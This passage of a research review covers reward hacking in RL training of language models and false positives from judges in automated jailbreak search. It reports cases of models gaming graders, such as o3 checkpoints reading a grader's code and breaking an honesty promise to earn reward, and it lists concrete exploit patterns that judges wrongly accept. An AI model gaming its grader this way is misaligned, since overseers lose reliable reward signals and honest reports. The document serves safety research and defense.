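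Dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't settle the dispute either, though some critics had suggested it would because that leaves the policy nothing to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO.

Part of this disagreement is about things experiments can measure: which flaws a policy finds, how soon it finds them, and how long a repair delays the next exploit.

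### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

To measure these things, Lyu and colleagues began with 14 response patterns that judges are known to accept wrongly. These included a lone "{", random characters, a single word such as "True", an opener with nothing after it, a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Rule-based detectors assigned a response to a pattern only if the pattern made up most of the response, so a genuine attempt that began with "Thought process:" did not count.

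The researchers measured the false-positive rate of seven judges on each pattern by submitting a fixed example of the pattern as the answer to 471 math problems. The judges had from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. One judge had a false-positive rate of at most 0.4% for every pattern, while others accepted some of the examples on most problems.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It almost never produced the patterns on its own, so the researchers raised its propensities by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. A pattern that was rare in one version was therefore common in another, while each judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same. This let the study test the effect of propensity experimentally,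 rather than by comparing flaws that were naturally common with ones that were naturally rare.

Before training, the researchers measured the propensities by sampling 4,000 responses from each policy on each set of problems. They also recorded each pattern's exposure, which is its propensity times the judge's false-positive rate.

One policy, for example, exploited claims of special authority before it exploited made-up explanations of why its answer was correct. It claimed authority in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted those claims 61% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 undeserved rewards per step. The judge accepted made-up explanations 90% of the time, but the policy wrote them in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4.

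There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three policies, and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems only, to check whether the findings carried over. The last three used policies without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when, in two successive tests, accepted wrong answers of that kind were up at least five percentage points from the start of training.

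Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 runs with exploitation, while the false-positive rate identified it in 6 and propensity in 2. In 5 of these runs, the pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict exploitation. A judge trained specifically to check math answers was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own responses, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one run.

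Exposure also predicted when exploitation set in. In the main runs, this happened at about step 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 2 would take about 140 steps and one with an exposure of 4 about 70. The researchers suggest that a takeover needs a roughly fixed number of undeserved rewards, since each winning pattern had collected a few hundred by then.

The 14 planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is far from normal. So the researchers ran six more experiments with only two planted patterns each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or the propensity, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

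| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Made-up explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Made-up explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
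| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, and within the predicted range of steps.

An attacker who can submit any text is not limited by propensity, so ranking flaws by exposure becomes ranking them by false-positive rate. An attacker would have used the made-up explanation in the first pair and "Thought process:" in the second. The two searches therefore favored different flaws in the same judge, even though each could have used either flaw. This is direct evidence against premise 2 as stated, because training first exploited the error it met most often, which was not the worst error in half of the 12 main runs with exploitation.

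The evidence comes from one small policy, which limits how far it generalizes. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of that policy, so they are not fully independent. The detectors covered only the 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might produce others.

### Why hacking needed hard problems

All the exploitation in the study occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the policy did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The size of the advantage partly explains this difference. On hard problems, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, and an accepted response received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to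 0.8.

The other part is that rejected examples of a pattern count against it. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. If *f* is the pattern's false-positive rate and *q* is the overall share of responses accepted, the average advantage is about

(*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

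For example, a phrase that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of about 1 when *q* is 21%, as on hard problems. When *q* is 65%, as on easy ones, its average advantage is slightly below zero, and training makes the phrase rarer. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity, and the resulting score separated exploited patterns from the rest even better than exposure did, mainly because it correctly ranked the easy-problem patterns lower. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

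Other experiments support the role of honest reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied policies that turned from hacking to honest solving and then back to hacking. The researchers lowered the limit on how many correct responses could contribute to each training update from 50 to 10. Both policies tested returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of easy and hard problems, because only the supply of honest reward changed. When the researchers made the problems easier instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking.

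In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), hacking began about 70 steps later on average with an easier dataset than with a harder one. The researchers worried that easier problems might only delay hacking, so they extended the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps. The rates of hacking and honest success hardly changed.

An adversary in the strict sense would attack a judge as readily on easy problems as on hard ones, because it has no interest in solving either. A policy in training takes whichever route earns more reward at the time, and that can be honest work. This difference also suggests a limit to the analogy with KataGo, whose opponent had no realistic chance of winning by ordinary play.

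### What happens after the first hack

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited a second pattern after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. In the table, the policy exploited "{" first against Qwen2.5-7B and "Thought process:" ten steps later. By the end of that run, the second pattern had replaced the first.

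The comparison within groups explains the order. At the start, the judge accepts only about a fifth of responses, so both patterns are well above average, and the more common one is rewarded more often. The judge accepts "{" about 69% of the time, so once most responses are "{", the average is also about 69% and another "{" gains little. "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, is still above average and continues to become more common.

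Training thus moves the policy toward the flaw that the judge accepts most often, which is the one an attacker would choose, but only if the policy still writes responses that exploit it. In the first run in the table, the made-up explanation had the higher false-positive rate, but the policy had stopped writing it by the time the claim of authority took over, so the less effective hack stayed. Among the flaws that the policy continues to sample, more training narrows the gap between its search and an attacker's. But when one hack takes over, the policy can stop sampling others, and training can then no longer find them.

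The researchers also tested whether a developer could prevent exploitation by repairing one flaw. They repeated four of the hard-problem runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and exploitation occurred in all four. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate when the judge was tested alone, but the policy exploited the same flaw as before.

In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that had won the original run, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. In one run, the pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it. In the other, they predicted that the fake system notice would win, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for responses in general. The claim of authority won instead, although it ranked third by exposure, just behind the made-up explanation (2.04 compared with 2.15).

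In the argument about fresh feedback, delays of 10 and 20 steps support FAR.AI's worry that a policy can move on to another flaw faster than people can correct the reward model, at least when the other flaws are already common in its responses. But the researchers had planted 14 flaws and blocked only one. A policy with a single common flaw might have had no other to exploit after a repair, and a human rater who marked down all empty responses would have blocked several of the flaws at once. The study did not test whether a correction carries over to similar flaws, as the critics hope, since each rule rejected only one pattern.

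### Hacks that nobody planted

Without planting, this policy would have been very slow to find any of the 14 patterns. Its 174,760 natural responses contained 19 examples, an exposure of less than 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every one. If the relation between exposure and timing held that far outside the tested range, exploitation would take about 10,000 steps. One run with an unplanted policy produced only five such responses in 300 steps.

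Yet the policy trained by Zhao and colleagues collapsed into empty openers that no one had planted, and so did the one that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen-7B. These collapses are easier to reconcile with the results of Lyu and colleagues if the policies already used such openers in honest solutions and only had to learn to stop after them. The detectors used by Lyu and colleagues would count a response that continued past its opener as an honest attempt, so the measured propensity would be close to zero even though the policy only had to stop after the opener to produce the hack. A larger policy, a different judge or a longer run may also have contributed.

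*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers gave judges known biases, and the policies began exploiting them at very different times, from step 68 to step 478. They began sooner when the favored feature tended to occur in responses that also did the task well. Suppose a judge overrates headings, and early in training the better answers happen to have them. Rewarding good answers then makes headings more common, long before the policy writes headings in place of content. If good answers lack the favored feature, the policy has to come across it separately.

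The latest of those starting points falls well after the 300 steps in the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues. The three runs without planted patterns therefore show only that hacking was slow to arise, not that it would never have arisen. The invented rules that Liu and colleagues found also began to earn much more reward only after 700 to 1,000 steps. No one would have listed those responses as known patterns beforehand.

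A policy's starting point doesn't fully determine when it will begin to hack, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses used a loophole. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached onset later than others that had hacked less. Onset also differed between repeated runs with the same settings, and changed with the learning rate and the order of the problems. Drawing more responses per problem made onset earlier, as we would expect if it depends on how often the policy comes across a loophole.

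This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared different flaws within the same run. Those flaws shared a policy, a judge and a set of problems, so any other influence on the run affected them all. Deng and colleagues compared different policies and training settings, where initial frequency is only one of several influences. To predict when hacking would begin, they built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct, hacking or other response to each problem. It learns from past runs how a batch of rewarded responses changes those chances, for the same problem and for others. Treating each problem separately would miss much of the spread, because a small policy that learns a loophole on one problem may then use it on the next.

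They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs with the same settings to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much chance affects when a policy finds a loophole and starts to amplify it.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, and training went 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant, even though the loopholes were the same. A search for the worst loophole would have found it whatever the order of the problems, so the effect of order is further evidence that policies find errors less directly than such a search does.

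### Policies that aim at the grader

So far, a policy has had to write a flawed response by chance before training could reward it. A model that reasons before answering could find such responses sooner by working out what its grader is likely to reward. That would make it much more like a human attacker, who studies a judge before submitting anything.

Some alignment researchers have argued since 2022 that designers should never build an agent whose goal is a grader's approval. Such an agent predicts the grade for each plan it considers and carries out the plan with the highest predicted grade. A grade reflects both the plan's real quality and the grader's error, so the more plans the agent compares, the more its choice depends on finding a large error in its favor. With enough plans, the one it chooses is likely to be one that fools the grader. For example, an agent that cares only about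 the result of a water test has a reason to look for ways to cheat it. An agent that cares about clean water may still make mistakes, but it has no reason to look for them. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce this adversarial effect.

The argument concerns what the finished agent aims at, not whether to use a grader during training. A reward changes the policy's weights, but the resulting policy need not aim at reward or even represent it. It may have learned to do the task, or it may have picked up a habit that happens to score well. In the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, training made short openers more and more common, but nothing in the collapse suggests that the policy understood it was fooling a judge.

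Critics of the argument reply that giving an agent its goal directly has the same weakness in another place. If training rewards pictures of clean water by mistake, the agent may come to value the pictures and pursue them just as hard. This also looks like an exploit to the designer, even though the agent isn't fooling anyone by its own standards. The critics also point out that a grader only has to be good enough that this agent can't find an error it would gain from exploiting, and that designers can keep improving the grader.

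These are good reasons to doubt that avoiding approval-seeking agents would solve alignment, but the distinction that matters for premise 2 remains. An agent that models its grader and searches for whatever the grader will approve is an adversary in the strict sense, within the limits of its knowledge and ability, while a policy that has only acquired a rewarded habit is not. Experiments are needed to determine how often real training produces the first kind.

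In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to answer it with checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, without safety training. A model that does what the grader rewards will behave like one that does what its developers want unless the two goals conflict. To create a conflict, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. The difference in behavior between the copies shows how much the model's choices depend on what it believes the grader rewards.

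In one test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, the late checkpoints also sided with the grader more than the early ones did. Early and late checkpoints differed little when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, so the models had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

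Training on reward hacks had a similar effect. The researchers took a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests and measured how far its behavior moved toward the grader's supposed preferences. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the one trained to cheat. Learning to exploit one grader can apparently make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in general, which would help a policy look for flaws it has never sampled.

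Still, these experiments measured how the models acted when researchers gave them beliefs, mostly false, about a grader. They did not test whether the models could discover a real judge's flaws. The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would have had.

Højmark and colleagues also give examples in which a model learned about its grader by itself. In one, a checkpoint found the grading program among its files, saw that the program checked for a particular pattern, and added code with that pattern to an unrelated task. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In tests designed to bring out this behavior, the two o3 checkpoints they examined reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and acted to please the grader in 39% to 42%. The second range is higher,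 so reading a model's reasoning would probably miss some cases in which it acts to please the grader.

A model that can read its grader's code, or guess what the grader checks, can exploit a flaw as soon as it works the flaw out, without needing hundreds of lucky responses first. Exposure would still describe how fast the rewards arrive, but the propensity could jump from almost zero to a substantial share of responses within a single run. A developer who measured propensities only at the start would then identify only the flaws that the policy was likely to meet by chance, and would need to measure again during training to catch the ones it had found by reasoning.

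## When the jailbreak search fools its own judge

An automated jailbreak search relies on a judge to decide which attempts worked, because nobody can read thousands of replies to every request. The judge's score is a proxy for whether the target model gave a harmful reply. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the score rises even though the jailbreak failed. This is reward hacking, because the search is exploiting the judge's errors instead of the target's.

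### Rare successes and common errors

Suppose 0.1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. The judge recognizes 90% of these but also wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. Out of 10,000 attempts, 10 succeed, and the judge recognizes 9 of them. It also counts about 200 of the 9,990 failures as successes, so only about 4% of the successes it reports are real.

Benchmarks usually count a request as jailbroken if the judge marks any attempt at it as a success. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If 0.1% of attempts really succeed, also independently, the chance of at least one real success in 100 attempts is 9.5%.

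This may be hard to predict from a judge's results on a test set, because test sets often contain many more real successes than a search does. The table shows how the same judge would perform as successes become rarer.

| Attempts that truly succeed | Judge's overall accuracy | Credited attempts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 10% | 97% | 83% |
| 1% | 98% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 4% |

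Error rates of this size are realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated evaluator with human labels and reports that it counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of real ones. For requests about chemical threats, it counted 7.6% of failures as successes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the evaluator with the fewest false positives counted 5.8% of failures as successes in one set of replies and 3.9% in another.

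However, the 87% figure holds only if every failure is equally likely to fool the judge. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly credits 20% of failures on a tenth of the requests and none on the rest. Its average false-positive rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts produce false successes on only about 10% of requests. How much a search inflates its results therefore depends on how the judge's errors cluster across requests as well as on their average rate.

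Judges can also miss harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority votes of human annotators on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general language models prompted as judges were right about 81% to 94% of the replies they flagged, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. These three were small open models with untuned instructions, so better judges may miss less. Still, the same replies could give a high or low jailbreak success rate depending on which judge scored them.

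### Human labels on flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examines which replies a judge counts as successful attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from a standard test set, *HarmBench* (2024). A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people then labeled 6,642 of those it had flagged on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A reply labeled 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if its instructions would not have worked.

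By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged replies were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way around, but the counts fit its report that there were fewer replies at higher harm ratings.) The figure depends on the mix of attacks and models in the sample. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% and 93.0% of replies in two test sets. These results are compatible because, as the table above shows, a judge can be right about most replies even if most of those it flags are harmless.

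The researchers then gave four other judges 2,746 of the labeled replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was close to that, but it varied with the attack and the target model. When the attack was only asking repeatedly, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the score needed to flag a reply didn't solve the problem. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from the Llama model, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

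The paper attributes these failures to differences between the replies used to validate judges and those that attacks produce. Attacks can make a model's output garbled or strange, models differ in style, and subtle propaganda is harder to recognize than explicit violence.

The selection of replies also explains part of the result. The sample contained only replies that StrongREJECT had judged to be jailbreaks, rightly or wrongly, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge handles easily. The harmless replies that remained were unusually hard to classify. "Coin flip" is therefore too harsh a description of how judges perform on all replies, but it fairly describes how well these four could check another judge's positive verdicts. We can't tell from the study how many real jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the replies it didn't flag.

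False positives inflated the success rates of repeated-sampling attacks the most, because these attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and each failed attempt was another chance for a false positive. In the comparison that the paper highlights, repeated sampling fell from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each reported rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

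The original results for this attack hold up better. When Hughes and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand, they found false-positive rates of 1% to 6% for most models attacked with text, including 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates were much higher for Circuit Breaking and Cygnet, two models hardened against jailbreaks, at 43% and 38%. These percentages are presumably shares of the flagged replies, because a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of all failed attempts would have flagged nearly every request within a few hundred tries. The two studies used different judges and mostly different targets, so the inflation in one can't be used to estimate the inflation in the other.

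### Fewer refusals, but no more harm

If an attack improved as it ran, later replies should be more harmful and easier for judges to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that human harm ratings and judge accuracy both stayed roughly flat over the course of the attacks. But these ratings cover only flagged replies, so they can't show whether later prompts produced more flagged replies.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) examined all the replies, which fell roughly into refusals, replies that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful replies. As a gradient-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B progressed, the model refused less often, but the share of its other replies that were harmful hardly changed. The researchers had expected this because the attack rewards the model for starting to agree, not for the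 content that follows. But a version of the attack that rewarded harm, as scored by a judge, followed almost the same pattern, and they couldn't explain why.

The two findings are not fully independent, because three researchers worked on both papers and Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT to score harm. But both findings fit the evidence from Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer, so an attack has little more to gain once it has removed the refusal.

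Removing a refusal can produce an irrelevant or incoherent reply as well as a harmful one, and a judge that checks only for refusals will count both as successes. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case when they translated requests into languages with little training data and translated the replies back. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while Qwen3-30B, following a detailed scoring guide, counted 2.7%. Vicuna-7B, one of the target models, had often treated the request as a translation exercise, and 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers reviewed merely repeated the request in English.

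The choice of judge also mattered when the same researchers repeated unchanged requests. Keyword matching found successes for twice as many requests as Qwen3-30B did. A trained classifier fell between them at 80% of requests, and one researcher estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Much of the apparent success under the cruder judges was judge error, but asking repeatedly did get past the model's refusals on many requests.

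### Attackers trained on a judge's verdicts

Simple repeated sampling doesn't learn from false successes, so the share of credited attempts that are real successes stays the same however long it runs. If a search trains on its judge's verdicts, that share can fall. In the example with a 0.1% success rate, the judge credits 22 failures for every real success, so most of the reward goes to failures. If those failures have something in common, training will make it more common. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker trained with reinforcement learning found a way to raise its score that gave no real evidence that the defense had failed.

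Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. In each round, a language model with about 20 billion parameters wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals against the safety filters of a financial-services system. An algorithm similar to GRPO rewarded the attacks that scored best within each group of 12. For many goals, a language model scored the attacks by judging whether the reply had broken the intended policy.

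The paper describes two ways such a system can reward the wrong thing. In one task, the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector. If the attacker omits or changes the data, the detector correctly finds nothing, and the attack appears to have worked. The bank's system therefore checks that the data is present before giving credit. The system can also credit an attack that achieves the wrong goal. In the paper's invented example, the goal is a chocolate-cake recipe, but the reply gives a person's email address and phone number, and the judge records a successful attack. Disclosing that data may well be a failure, but the attack was meant to elicit the recipe.

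To find real cases of the second kind, the researchers looked through breaks credited by Claude Opus 4.8 and picked out 274 whose written explanations suggested that the attack had missed its objective. One researcher reviewed the goals and replies by hand and found that all 274 had missed. Because these cases were chosen for looking suspicious, the result doesn't show how common such errors were among the roughly 60,000 recorded exchanges. It also doesn't show that the attacker had learned to exploit them. The paper distinguishes a judge's mistake from a strategy that takes advantage of it.

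The researchers also wanted a cheaper judge, so they trained Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, on about 48,500 of Opus's verdicts. On attacks left out of training, its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3%. Laya is therefore a good copy of Opus, but this agreement is little evidence that its verdicts are correct. Even a perfect copy would credit all 274 false breaks, as Opus did. The researchers did not test Laya on those cases.

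They tested another model, Jev, which they had not trained on Opus's verdicts. Jev agreed with Opus only 80.3% of the time but rejected 223 of the 274 false breaks, or 81%. Some of this is general strictness, since Jev also rejected about a third of all the breaks that Opus had credited. But it rejected the false breaks far more often, so it apparently caught some errors that Opus had missed. Laya agreed with Opus more often than Jev did, so a developer who compared the two on agreement alone would have chosen Laya.

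### What a success rate can support

False successes distort published measurements more than they increase the danger, because an attacker who wants harmful information will read the reply and notice if it is useless, while a researcher comparing attacks may see only the success rate. Scaling laws fitted to those measurements are distorted too.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for single attempts as

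measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate),

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* is its false-positive rate. In their example, two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each model's replies. Equal accuracy doesn't make a comparison fair.

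A judge's false positives can distort the evaluation of defenses. In the earlier example, the attack makes 100 attempts per request, each with a 0.1% chance of really succeeding, and the judge counts it as successful on about 88% of requests. Suppose a defense prevents none of the real successes but turns vague replies into clear refusals, which cuts the judge's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1%. The measured success rate falls to about 17%, although the model is no safer. False positives can also make a defense look worse than it is. Circuit Breaking trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to unsafe requests, which may explain why Hughes and colleagues found so many false positives for it.

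The standard remedies for an unreliable reward model also apply to a jailbreak judge. One is to use one judge to guide the search and another to score the result, just as a reward-model experiment keeps the gold reward out of training. *HarmBench* provides one classifier for development and reserves another for the final test. *JailbreakBench* (2024) bars submitted attacks and defenses from using its official judge.

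A second judge helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the running example, only 4% of the attempts that one judge credits are real. Requiring a second judge with the same error rates to agree raises that share to 67% if the two judges' errors are independent, but only to about 8% if the second judge repeats half of the first one's false positives. Shared errors are common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, and one judge was right on only 17% of the replies that all the others had misclassified. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting replies with a separate scorer reduced the measured success rate only modestly. The scorer and the final judge had been trained in the same way on similar data, so the small drop might mean that there were few false successes or that the two models shared their errors.

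Human audits avoid some of this, and checking flagged replies is efficient. If about a fifth of them are real successes, a reviewer who labels 100 at random can estimate that share with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Finding the successes that the judge missed is much harder because, in the example, only about one unflagged reply in 10,000 is a real success.

An audit of flagged replies also makes it possible to correct the measured success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao recommend this correction. The audit has to use replies from the same attack and target, because precision changes with the rate of real successes. Solving the equation from Chouldechova and colleagues for the true rate avoids that dependence but requires a very exact value of *f*. If the measured rate per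 attempt is 2.09%, an *f* of 2.0% gives the correct rate of 0.1%, while an *f* of 2.1% gives a negative rate. Estimating *f* with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 20,000 labeled failures.

The precision correction can also understate the risk. For 100 attempts per request, it reduces the measured 88% to 3.8%, the share of requests for which the first credited reply would be a real success. An attacker who keeps going after a useless reply would find a real success among the credited replies for 8.6% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several credited replies per request instead of stopping at the first, which better matches what a persistent attacker would do.

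## Which defenses carry over

A defense can change the model that gives the score, the search that exploits it, or the system around both. The owner of a scoring model can retrain it no matter who is attacking, so retraining has the best chance of working against both jailbreak search and reward hacking. A developer can change the search during training, but can't control how outsiders search for jailbreaks once they can send prompts to the finished model.

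### Training the scored model on attacks

Tamber and colleagues combined adversarial training with the usual training of a reward model on preferences. For each response in a batch, they made an altered copy with a single edit, such as swapped letters or an unrelated sentence. If the copy scored higher than the original, they added a penalty to the training loss:

*w* × (score of copy − score of original)².

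With *w* at 0.5, a copy that gains 2 points adds 2 to the loss, while one that gains 0.2 adds 0.02. Copies that score the same or lower add nothing. Nobody has to label the copies, because random edits of this kind should never make a response better.

The researchers used three kinds of edit: crude changes to letters and words, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, and inserted sentences. A fourth method left the text unchanged and slightly shifted the numbers that represent each token inside the model, in the direction that most increased the loss. The combined version used all four methods.

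They then attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 100 prompts, each with one preferred response and three rejected ones. The attacker edited a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one, testing 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. One attack, which never appeared in training, used a language model to suggest natural-sounding replacement words. For the inserted-sentence test, they instead added an unrelated sentence to the preferred response and counted any increase in score as a success. The table gives success rates.

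| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Shifted token representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

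Training against one type of attack protected against only some of the others. Training on gradient-guided swaps also helped against crude edits, which resemble those swaps, but did little against inserted sentences. In a search-ranking model, training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

Natural-sounding swaps succeeded almost as often as before, although the average number of steps they needed rose from 49 to 83. This is the most worrying result for policy training, because a policy also writes natural-sounding text. Some of these successes may be partly deserved, however. In one of the paper's examples, the swaps turned the end of a harmful answer into warnings, which a reward model might reasonably score a little higher.

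The size of the attack also matters. Against a search-ranking model trained on crude edits, a small search succeeded 9.3% of the time, while one that tested up to 16 times as many candidates succeeded 78.0% of the time. Adding ordinary training data does not replace adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three existing reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, and gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 68% to 88% of the time. The largest model was the most vulnerable to these swaps.

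To test whether a reward model hardened against edits also resists exploitation by a policy, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' responses. With a KL penalty of 0.01, it preferred the policy trained against the moderately hardened model 46.3% of the time and the policy trained against the ordinary model 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. With a penalty of 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The policies trained against hardened models also stayed closer to their starting point.

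Hardening against text attacks carried over to policy training, but the benefit was small, and stronger hardening gave no significant further improvement. There may have been little hacking to prevent, since the policy trained on the ordinary reward model still beat its starting point by 55.5% to 39.2%. The final judge was a language model, so some hacks could have fooled both it and the reward model.

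Tamber and colleagues did not test chat models, but they review studies that did. In those studies, training chat models on shifted token representations often made them resist several families of jailbreak, but also made them somewhat less useful. By contrast, combined training only slightly lowered the average accuracy of the reward models in the table on two benchmarks, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues suggest extending their penalty to chat models by penalizing edits to a prompt that make a safe answer less likely and an unsafe one more likely. This is close to training on ReGap, the quantity that the attack by Xie and colleagues lowers, but neither paper tests it as a defense.

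### Training a policy to find the errors

People wrote the list of edits used above. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes Adv-RM, which instead trains a language model to attack a reward model by writing whole responses. The attacker's reward is highest when the target reward model scores a response above average and a second reward model scores it very low. The second model's score has about ten times the weight of the target's, which steers the attacker toward responses that are bad as well as overrated.

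The researchers kept the attacks that received unusually different scores from the two reward models. They paired each with a good ordinary response to the same prompt, labeled the attack as the worse response, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

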